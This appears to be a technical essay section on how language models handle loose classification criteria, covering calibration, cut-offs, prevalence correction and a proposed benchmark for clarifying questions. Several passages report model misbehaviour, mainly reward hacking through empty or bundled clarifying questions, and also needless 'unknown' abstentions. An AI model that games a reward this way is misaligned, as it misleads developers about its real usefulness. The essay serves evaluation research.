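Some definitions are likelier than others. If w_d is the probability that the user means definition d, and y_d is 1 when the item belongs under that definition and 0 when it doesn't, then the probability that the item should get a "yes" is

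p = Σ w_d · y_d.

Suppose a model considers the five climate criteria from the earlier section and gives "any link" a 5% chance of being what the user meant, "one step" 35%, "mentions" 25%, "discusses" 20% and "mainly about" 15%. The probability p that a paper should be included is the sum of the chances for the criteria it meets. The cement kiln paper meets only the first two, so its p is 0.40. The dam sensor paper also meets "mentions" and gets 0.65. The heat pump survey meets all but "mainly about" and gets 0.85, while the psalter paper meets only "any link" and gets 0.05. These weights are invented, but they show how a model's doubt about a borderline item comes from not knowing which definition the user meant. Once the user picks one, each p becomes 0 or 1, unless the abstract leaves out a fact needed to apply it.

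### Why the model's own probability is a poor guide

In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the probability on "yes" could not be used directly as p, since the models' average confidence in their yes/no labels was above 95% whether the labels were right or wrong. The science answer whose label changed from "correct" to "partial" shows the same problem, because the model was nearly certain each time.

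A user can correct the model's scores by labelling articles themselves. If the model scores 100 articles above 0.95 and the librarian accepts 60 of them, an article scored in that range has about a 60% chance of being accepted. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) instead gives the screening model uncertainty estimates from a separate classifier.

Borderline items need a separate calibration check, because results on easy items can hide poor calibration on borderline ones. Suppose a model claims 99% confidence on every article in a file of 1,000, and is right on 99% of the 900 clear articles and 60% of the 100 borderline ones. It is right about 95% of the time overall, so it looks only slightly overconfident. But on the borderline articles, where the user most needs a warning, its claimed confidence is 39 percentage points too high.

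### Yes/no, graded and "cannot tell" labels

A yes/no label is simple for a program to read, but it fixes the cut-off before anyone has seen the results. A graded label lets the user choose the cut-off afterwards. For the climate articles, the grades could range from "any link" to "mainly about", and the librarian could sort the spreadsheet by grade and choose where to stop.

Grades may also reduce leniency. When Yu and colleagues asked for a grade from 0 to 3 and counted only 2 and 3 as relevant, the models over-marked less than when they answered yes or no. But the exact grades agreed with people less than yes/no labels did, scoring 0.09 to 0.24 compared with 0.16 to 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance. A user can probably trust a cut between low and high grades more than the difference between a 2 and a 3.

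Models can overuse a "cannot tell" label for borderline items. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 logic questions that each had a definite true or false answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect, because the models used the extra word to express doubt.

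Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions on which the models had used it. The models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues take as evidence that the models could have answered. But guessing would have got 50% right. If the models could answer some of these questions and guessed on the rest, they could answer only about a third, so much of the abstaining was reasonable. The stated reasons for abstaining look worse, because at least 94.6% of the time they were that the question was unanswerable, when every question had an answer.

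Mamaev and colleagues saw another failure with claims that might be fake news. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled all 50 texts in one batch "indeterminate", then labelled them all "exclude" when the researchers reran the same prompt. A column full of "cannot tell" might therefore contain very little information about the individual items.

The label works better when the prompt ties it to a specific reason, which it could do by offering "the text lacks the information" and "the definition doesn't cover this" as separate answers. A crowd of unknown size belongs under the first, and somebody can look up the full report. The film study belongs under the second, and the librarian could settle every article like it by clarifying the definition once.

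*An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) describes a tool that returns yes, no or maybe with a confidence from 0 to 100, and keeps items with weak evidence so that people can check them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) recommends that software decide only the papers on which every run or model agrees, and that people read the rest and a sample of the unanimous ones. The sample is needed because models can all make the same mistake.

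### Where to put the cut-off

The right cut-off depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If C_FP is the cost of marking an item that doesn't belong (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of missing one that does (a false negative), then by the rule used earlier for medical reviews, the model should mark the item when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The probability cut-off is 0.1 if a miss is nine times worse than a false mark, and 0.9 if a false mark is nine times worse than a miss, as it might be when the mark cancels a heating and cooling grant. A tool that outputs the more likely of "yes" and "no" uses a cut-off of 0.5, which weights the two mistakes equally even if nobody chose that.

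Here are the climate articles again, with the probabilities from the invented weights.

| Article | p | Cut-off 0.1 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine flowering | 1.00 | yes | yes | yes |
| Heat pump survey | 0.85 | yes | yes | no |
| Dam sensor | 0.65 | yes | yes | no |
| Cement kiln | 0.40 | yes | no | no |
| Psalter drawings | 0.05 | no | no | no |

Any item that meets one criterion in the list also meets every broader one, so choosing a cut-off amounts to choosing an interpretation. A cut-off of 0.1 gives the same labels as "one step", 0.5 the same as "mentions", and 0.9 the same as "mainly about".

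A "cannot tell" label can be added to the same calculation with C_R, the penalty for having a person decide. Referring the item to a person gives the lowest expected penalty when p lies between C_R/C_FN and 1 − C_R/C_FP. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false mark, 3 for a miss and 0.3 for a referral. The model should leave out anything below 0.1, mark anything above 0.7 and refer the rest. Of the five articles, only those on the dam sensor and the kiln would go to the librarian. If the penalty for referral is too high, no value of p falls in the referral range, and the model should either mark the item or leave it out.

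All of this requires calibrated probabilities, so that about 90% of the items scored 0.9 actually belong. If a model scores nearly every item above 0.95 or below 0.05, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 changes almost no labels, even when wrongly excluding an item is much worse than wrongly including one. Scores can also become inaccurate when the base rate changes. Suppose a score of 0.9 was accurate on a test set where half of the items belonged. In a new file where 5% belong and the items are otherwise similar, the odds of 9 to 1 shrink by a factor of 19, and the true probability is about 0.32.

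Users often choose the cut-off by looking at the scores. *TiAb Review Plugin* describes a slider that the user sets after the run and that previews how many papers each cut-off would include. *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery* (2026) reports a search for software tools that averaged two models' probabilities and put the cut-off at 0.90, where the sorted scores began to fall quickly. The search kept 569 of 3,233 papers, and a comparison with human labels gave 93.3% precision and 90.9% recall. The cut-off worked well there, but it was based on the shape of the curve, and a user for whom missing a tool was a serious problem would have had reason to set it lower.

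### Correcting the total with a hand-checked sample

Sometimes the user mainly wants to know how many items belong. The number of marked items can be far off, but we can correct it if we know how often the model errs. The marked share m combines correct marks and false ones. With b for the true share, r for recall and s for specificity,

m = r·b + (1 − s)(1 − b).

Solving for b gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to labels from language models:

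b = (m + s − 1) / (r + s − 1).

In the 1,000-item example from the first section, the model marked 42.9% of the items, with 98% recall and 60% specificity. The formula gives 0.029 / 0.58 = 0.05, so the true share is 5%.

This corrects the count without changing any label. The user now knows that about 50 items belong, but the spreadsheet still has 429 marked items and doesn't show which 49 are correct. A count can even look right because mistakes cancel out. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a model made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, so the estimated rate was off by only 4 percentage points although 24 labels were wrong.

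To use the formula, the user labels a sample by hand and compares those labels with the model's to estimate r and s. When the model is poor, small errors in s change the corrected share a lot. If the true specificity in the example were 58% instead of 60%, the corrected share would be 1.6%, and at 62% it would be 8.2%. If the user estimates s from 200 items that don't belong, the uncertainty in s alone gives b a 95% range from zero to about 16%.

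In that situation the user might as well ignore the model. Labelling a random sample of 200 items by hand and counting those that belong would give an estimate of 5%, plus or minus about 3 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes unstable when r + s is close to 1. It also considers a method that starts from the count in the hand-labelled sample and adjusts it for the difference between the share of items the model marked in the sample and the share it marked in the whole file. This method uses the model's labels only as far as they improve the estimate.

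The correction is more useful when the model is accurate and the file is large. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 hand-labelled pairs to check how well GPT-5.4 recognised similar items in peer reviews, then applied the result to 65,704 pairs. Recall was 87.1% and specificity 96.8%, so a marked share of 10% becomes a corrected share of about 8%. If the marked share were below 3.2%, the corrected share would be negative, and the researchers set such values to zero.

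Specificity matters most for rare categories. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) explains that when very few items belong, false positives cause most of the error in the total. If a category covers 0.5% of items, a model with 90% recall that wrongly marks 1% of the others will mark about 1.4% of all items, nearly three times the true share. Estimating specificity also requires enough hand-checked items outside the category. In the recommender study, one catalogue's hand-checked sample had only three such items, and three of that catalogue's four corrected shares came out below zero.

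The formula assumes that r and s are constant across the file. Batching can break this assumption, so the model should label the hand-checked items in the same format as the rest, with the same number of items per prompt. The person checking shouldn't see the model's answers.

The Rogan-Gladen correction adjusts the model's total towards the judgement of whoever labelled the sample, even if the sample is large and carefully labelled. When four people looked for straw men in the same 151 items, one would have put the true share at 5% and another at 28%. So if the librarian is going to use the list, they should label the sample themselves.

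## How to test a model's response to vague criteria

A hand-labelled sample shows how often a model's labels match one person's reading of the criterion, but not whether the model identified other readings or what it reported to the user about them. Several groups have tested how AI agents handle other kinds of incomplete instructions, and a test for loose criteria in bulk screening can take most of its design from their tests.

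### Removing details from complete tasks

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took long office, coding and tool-use tasks that agents could already do at least in part, and removed one or two details from each. A model picked out the removable details and sorted them into four kinds: goal, constraints, inputs and background context. The researchers then ran agents on the shortened tasks and called a task outcome-critical if the agents always failed without the detail, divergent if the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably filled the gap themselves. The set has 285 shortened tasks. The benign ones are useful as a control, because asking about them is mostly wasted effort.

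The agents could question a simulated user, played by GPT-4.1, who had the original task and a list of what was missing. The agents' instructions also included the warning "This task may be missing critical information." The results therefore show how often models ask questions after a warning, and the rates would probably be lower without one.

The table's first three columns of figures cover the tool-use tasks, which come from the MCP-Atlas benchmark. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. The last two columns are shares of the trials in which the agent asked something.

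| Model | Trials with a question | Solved without a user | Gain with a user | Over-asking | Under-asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | +32 points | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | +31 points | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | +32 points | 22% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | +26 points | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | +21 points | 8% | 31% |

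An agent over-asks when it asks too many questions, including ones about details that weren't missing, and under-asks when it asks too few for the amount that was missing. The under-asking figures leave out every trial in which the agent asked nothing. Gemini 3 Flash asked nothing in half of its MCP-Atlas trials and in all of its trials on the coding tasks, so its under-asking figure of 31% may well understate how often it asks too little.

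Another model sorted these failures into seven types. The most common was a badly formed question, which appeared in 97% of the trials where GPT-5.2 asked questions. Usually the agent had packed several questions into one.

The agents also behaved differently depending on what they were told about the user. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 trials. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124, and the user's answers improved its results less.

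Pu and colleagues tried replacing a detail in the instructions with vague words as well as deleting it. For example, an instruction to colour some cells sky blue, with the exact colour code, became "a specific shade of blue". Gemini 3 Flash solved 19% of the office tasks with vague wording and 30% of those with deletions. They suggest that an agent is prompted to ask when a detail is obviously missing, but makes a confident wrong assumption when the wording is vague. A loose screening criterion is a vague phrase, but the published set uses only deletions.

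They also discarded any shortened task that had turned into a different but complete one. If a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses its age range, an agent can still follow it as written by returning all users. "Relates at all to climate change" is also complete as written, so this filter would probably have discarded it.

### Asking often and asking at the right time

The IN3 dataset labels tasks as vague or clear. To build it, Qian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Me More!*, had GPT-4 generate everyday requests from human-written examples. Annotators, working from GPT-4's suggestions, then decided whether each request was vague, what was missing and how much each missing detail mattered. For example, "Locate the best yoga class in my city" omits the city, which is essential, and the meaning of "best", which matters less. The test set has 95 vague requests and only 13 clear ones.

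In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to ask only when a question would improve the result. On IN3, it asked a question in response to 85.6% of the vague requests. Its judgement accuracy, the share of all 108 requests on which it correctly chose whether to ask or go ahead, was 83.95%.

A model that asked about every request would beat both figures without using any judgement. It would ask about 100% of the vague requests, and its judgement accuracy would be 95/108, or 88%. The two figures imply that the trained model asked about 11 of the 39 clear requests it saw over three runs, or 28%. If the vague and clear groups are weighted equally, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that always asks. The asking rate and the accuracy need to be reported separately, and the accuracy is hard to interpret without the mix of vague and clear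 requests. Thirteen clear requests are also too few, since each one is worth almost eight points of the clear-request score.

Even a well-timed question may not get the missing information. The same model recovered 68% of the missing details on IN3, weighted by importance.

The training method could also be used to measure how much a question helps. Starting from the same point in a conversation, the researchers have the model continue several times after asking a particular question and several times without asking it, keeping the user and goal the same. The average difference in results shows how much the question helped. In their example, an assistant has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about an arrival deadline would help with the choice, but asking which airline the user prefers would only reveal something about the user.

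### Comparing incomplete requests with complete ones

The simulated user is the least realistic part of these tests, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, managed without one. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 agent tasks: a complete one, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), for 20,160 runs in total. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate what an answer would have been worth, they replaced the result of each run that asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version:

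estimated success = (1 − C)·J + C·F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded, and F is the success rate on the complete version. This raised the average success rate on tasks with a missing goal from 12.5% to 36.6%. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that one question would have recovered all the missing information.

Failures were hardest to see when the request left out a constraint. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, about the same as with complete instructions, but every finished run broke an unstated rule. It is harsh to blame an agent for that, but the result shows why a tester can't judge a model by whether it finishes the task. The same problem applies to screening, because a model given a loose criterion will nearly always return a full column of labels.

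How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Averaged over the incomplete versions, agents in one harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

Wen and colleagues sorted their research agents' responses into going ahead unaware of the gap, going ahead on a stated assumption, and asking. These categories are close to complying, flagging and asking first. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which varies the clarity of server-maintenance instructions while keeping the correct action fixed, separates clarifying questions from refusals, postponements and empty replies. A screening test needs that distinction too, because a model may refuse because of the category itself, and a careless count would record the refusal as caution.

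### A proposed test: the same items under wider criteria

The rest of this design is a proposal. Some parts have precedents, but none of the work cited here combines them or applies them to a loose criterion in a bulk task.

The tester draws 400 abstracts at random from a real collection. The model labels all of them under each of the five climate criteria, from "mainly about" to "any link", and then under "relates at all to climate change". If the model marks an abstract under "discusses", it should also mark it under "mentions", so a program can count contradictions without human labels.

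The sixth set of labels shows how the model interprets the loose wording. If its labels for "relates at all" match its labels for "any link" on 390 abstracts but match its labels for "one step" on only 250, the model has been searching for connections, which few users want.

Each criterion also needs a reworded version with the same meaning, such as "has any connection with", and a second run with the original wording. If 9% of the labels change with the new wording but 6% change when the tester reruns the original, the wording explains little of the change. Mamaev and colleagues compared definitions and rewordings this way for protests, but did not measure whether the model would raise the problem with a user.

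### Clear requests, to catch needless questions

Every vague request in the test needs two comparison requests that use the same file. One includes a full definition, like the librarian's. The other is deliberately broad: "Mark every article that mentions climate change, even in passing. I know that will be a lot." The model doesn't need to ask a clarifying question about either request, or to warn the second user that the criterion is broad.

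The three kinds of request should appear equally often, unlike in IN3. They should all state the same purpose for the list, because the model has a better reason to ask for clarification when the user wants to delete articles than when they want to browse them.

### Several sets of correct labels

With a single set of correct labels, the tester can't distinguish a model that chose the wrong reading from one that applied its reading badly, so the test needs correct labels under every definition. Because the five criteria are nested, a reader only has to record the narrowest one that each abstract meets, and a program can fill in the other labels. Questions that the nested criteria don't cover, such as whether the ice ages count, need their own yes-or-no label. At 89 seconds per abstract, one reader needs about ten hours for 400. Two readers should label the abstracts independently, and the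 tester should keep their disagreements as a record of which items are borderline.

If a model's labels closely match one definition but the user had another in mind, the model should have asked which one the user meant. A clarifying question might not help if the labels match none of the definitions, which seems to be at least partly the case with ChatGPT's labels for the humanities grants.

### A user with a hidden definition

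In the conversational version, a simulated user has one of these definitions in mind but writes only the loose criterion. If the model asks whether the cement kiln counts, a program can look up the answer in the correct labels for that definition, so the reply doesn't depend on another model's opinion. Questions about rules need answers written in advance or by a model. Some simulated users should be able to judge items but not state a rule, and some should only repeat "anything related".

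The hidden definitions should come from people. The tester could ask 20 people who might use such a file to write a one-line criterion for their own purpose and then label 50 abstracts. Some will mean "at all" literally, and the test needs to include them because a model could otherwise score well by quietly narrowing every criterion it gets. Pranav M R and colleagues report their results by the number of hidden details, which would be worth doing here too, since one user might differ from the obvious reading only on the ice ages and another on four separate points.

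A model can't know which definition a user has in mind, so its score needs a baseline. In the example with ten invented climate abstracts, the user writes "related to climate change" and is equally likely to mean "one step", "mentions", "discusses" or "mainly about". Without asking, a model does best by marking each abstract that belongs under at least two of the four definitions, which gets an average of 1.75 of the ten labels wrong. A model that averages about two errors without asking is therefore doing nearly as well as it can, and it would have to ask what the user means to make far fewer.

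### With and without somebody to reply

The tester should run the same items and criteria in four formats: a single call that accepts only "yes" or "no", a single call with room for a comment, a chat with the whole file attached, and an agent with access to a folder. In the first format, asking a question is an error, and the tester looks only at the labels. In the second, the tester also counts flags, but not questions. For the agent, the tester should record whether it asked any question before writing its script, and whether it asked before moving or deleting anything.

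The test instructions should not hint that something may be missing, except in a separate run that measures the hint's effect. Testers should also report which harness they used, because it made a large difference in the *AM-Bench* runs.

### Categories from both sides of politics

The tester runs pairs of categories that are equally vague but have different political associations. Some pairs use opposite sides of a single issue, such as gun control and gun rights. Nearly every article that relates at all to one also relates to the other, so the two lists should be almost the same. If a model marks 70 articles for one and 45 for the other, it is interpreting one category more broadly.

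To compare how a model treats paired groups, such as trade unions and business associations, the tester needs to build a file in which each item about one group has a copy about the other with the names changed. Readers with different politics should first label a sample, to check that they disagree about the two categories equally often. The tester then gives the model the same stated purpose for both groups and compares how often it asks for clarification, flags a concern or refuses, and how much it marks.

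### What to measure

The test produces six measures:

- Asking rate: the share of requests about which the model asks a clarifying question before it returns labels or acts. The rates for vague, clear and deliberately wide requests stay separate.
- Flagging rate: the share of replies that flag the criterion. A flag that names the reading used, or says how many items depend on it, counts separately from a general remark.
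- Share marked: the share of items labelled "yes" under each criterion.
- Labels that change with wording: the share of items whose label differs between two wordings with the same meaning, next to the share that differs between two identical runs.
- Calibration: how closely the model's stated confidence in a "yes" matches the share of the collected definitions under which the item belongs, with a separate figure for borderline items.
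- Total cost: the minutes the user spends answering questions and reading flags, plus the minutes it takes to fix the remaining wrong labels.

A test should measure the total time taken up by a model's errors and questions, because a high asking rate is neither good nor bad in itself. In an invented example, three models each label a file of 400 items, and each wrong label takes up 89 seconds and each question five minutes. The first model never asks, the second asks one question only when the request is vague, and the third always asks three. On the vague request they leave 90, 15 and 12 wrong labels respectively, and on the clear request they each leave 12.

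| Model | Vague request | Clear request | Average, half vague | Average, one in ten vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 134 min | 18 min | 76 min | 29 min |
| Asks when needed | 27 min | 18 min | 23 min | 19 min |
| Always asks three questions | 33 min | 33 min | 33 min | 33 min |

Always asking for clarification is much better than never asking when half of the requests are vague, but slightly worse when only one in ten is. A test with equal numbers of vague and clear requests can measure precisely how often a model asks about each kind. To predict how well the model will do in everyday use, testers have to weight those two rates by how common each kind of request is in practice.

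Pu and colleagues measured efficiency as the gain per question, which can favour a model that seldom asks. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of the five models, but it asked in only 18% of trials. GPT-5.2 had one of the lowest gains per question but gained more overall than Gemini 3 Pro. Pu and colleagues left accounting for the user's time to future work.

### How many items and how many conversations

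If a model marks a share p of n randomly chosen items, the 95% margin of error for the whole collection is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 400 items and a marked share of 60%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24/400) = 0.048, or about five percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, or 1,600.

Testing every criterion on the same items makes comparisons more precise. Suppose a wider wording changes 60 of 400 labels from "no" to "yes" and 20 from "yes" to "no", a net rise of ten percentage points in "yes" labels. The margin of error on that rise is about 4.3 points. It would be nearly seven if each wording were tested on a different set of 400 items.

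A random sample of 400 items may be too small to measure recall. If 5% belong, the sample has only 20 of them, and a model that finds 18 could have a true recall from about 70% to 97%. The tester can add items already known to belong, and extra borderline ones for calibration, as long as the marked share is calculated without them.

The asking rate is harder to estimate, because a conversation about 400 items yields only one observation of whether the model asks. If it asks in 12 of 20 conversations, the rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 points. Running one request hundreds of times doesn't solve this, since a model tends to treat the same request the same way. Suppose the tester runs 40 different requests ten times each, and the correlation between runs of the same request is 0.5. The 400 conversations are then equivalent to about 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 73, independent ones,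 and the margin of error is about 11 points. Writing more requests and running each fewer times would be better.

The political comparison needs the most requests. If a model asks a clarifying question on 50% of one side's requests and 40% of the other's, with 200 independent requests on each side, the difference is ten percentage points and the margin of error is almost ten.

### Users who answer too readily

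The simulated user in *LHAW* had instructions to find the missing values and give them exactly. A simulated user with a written definition of climate change might likewise recite all of it when the model asks "What do you mean?" The model would then get full marks for a question that a real user might answer only vaguely.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users talking to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people, and were about twice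 as likely to use polite phrases.

Telling the simulated user to behave more like a person may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings, some habits became more human, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The experiment was small, however, and *Lost in Simulation* reported some success with prompts that limited politeness.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds. In a screening test, those people should bring criteria they wrote for their own work, because someone playing a part from a script already knows the definition.

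### Model judges

A program can score the labels, but a person or a model has to judge whether a reply contains a real flag. Using a model is cheap but risky. Zhou and colleagues had people and GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 gave considerably higher ratings than people did for how human the agent seemed and how willing a user would be to use it again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the task had succeeded, so a tester can't correct for the bias by subtracting a constant from every score.

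The over-asking and under-asking rates in *LHAW* come from a model judge, and a different judge might produce different rates. In the *AM-Bench* study, GPT-5.5 identified the clarifying questions and the researchers then audited its labels. A screening test could use a model judge to identify flags, then audit its labels by having two people read a few hundred replies without seeing them.

Automatic checks often disagree with people's judgments. In the airline and shop tasks, people rated 71% of the conversations that failed the automatic check as successful, and a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Matching the hidden definition is only a proxy for whether the user would be happy with the list, so the people in the smaller set should also say whether they would use the list.

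### Rewards that produce empty questions

When developers train a model on a measure, the model learns the easiest way to raise it. For the asking rate, that is to open every job with "Could you tell me more?" *InfoPO* (2026) describes this risk for rewards based on how much a reply changes the model's next step, since a broad question can bring a long answer that changes a lot without supplying the missing detail. It checks for this by comparing questions that name a missing detail with generic ones, using replies of similar length.

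*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores questions with F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that address a real gap) and recall (the share of gaps that the questions address). The same score can be calculated for the early IN3 trials, where ten tasks had 24 missing details in total. Of Llama 2's 23 questions, 7 were necessary, compared with 7 of Mistral's 8 and 16 of GPT-4's 24. If each necessary question covered a different detail, Llama 2 scores 0.30, Mistral 0.44 and GPT-4 0.67, which puts Llama 2 last even though it asked almost as many questions as GPT-4.

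A model could still raise its precision by packing six questions into one, as GPT-5.2 seems prone to do, so the tester should count the parts of each question. The reward that Vijayvargiya and colleagues used for bug reports in *Asking What Matters* (2026) is harder to game, because its four components are weighted equally and raising one tends to lower another.

The proposed test can check questions more directly because it has correct labels under every definition. A question is useful if its possible answers lead to different labels. The answer to "Should I include the ice ages?" might change 14 labels out of 400, while the answer to "What is your project about?" changes none unless it happens to rule out one of the definitions. The test can also check the model's flags. If the model writes that 90 of the marked articles only mention climate change in passing, a program can count them.
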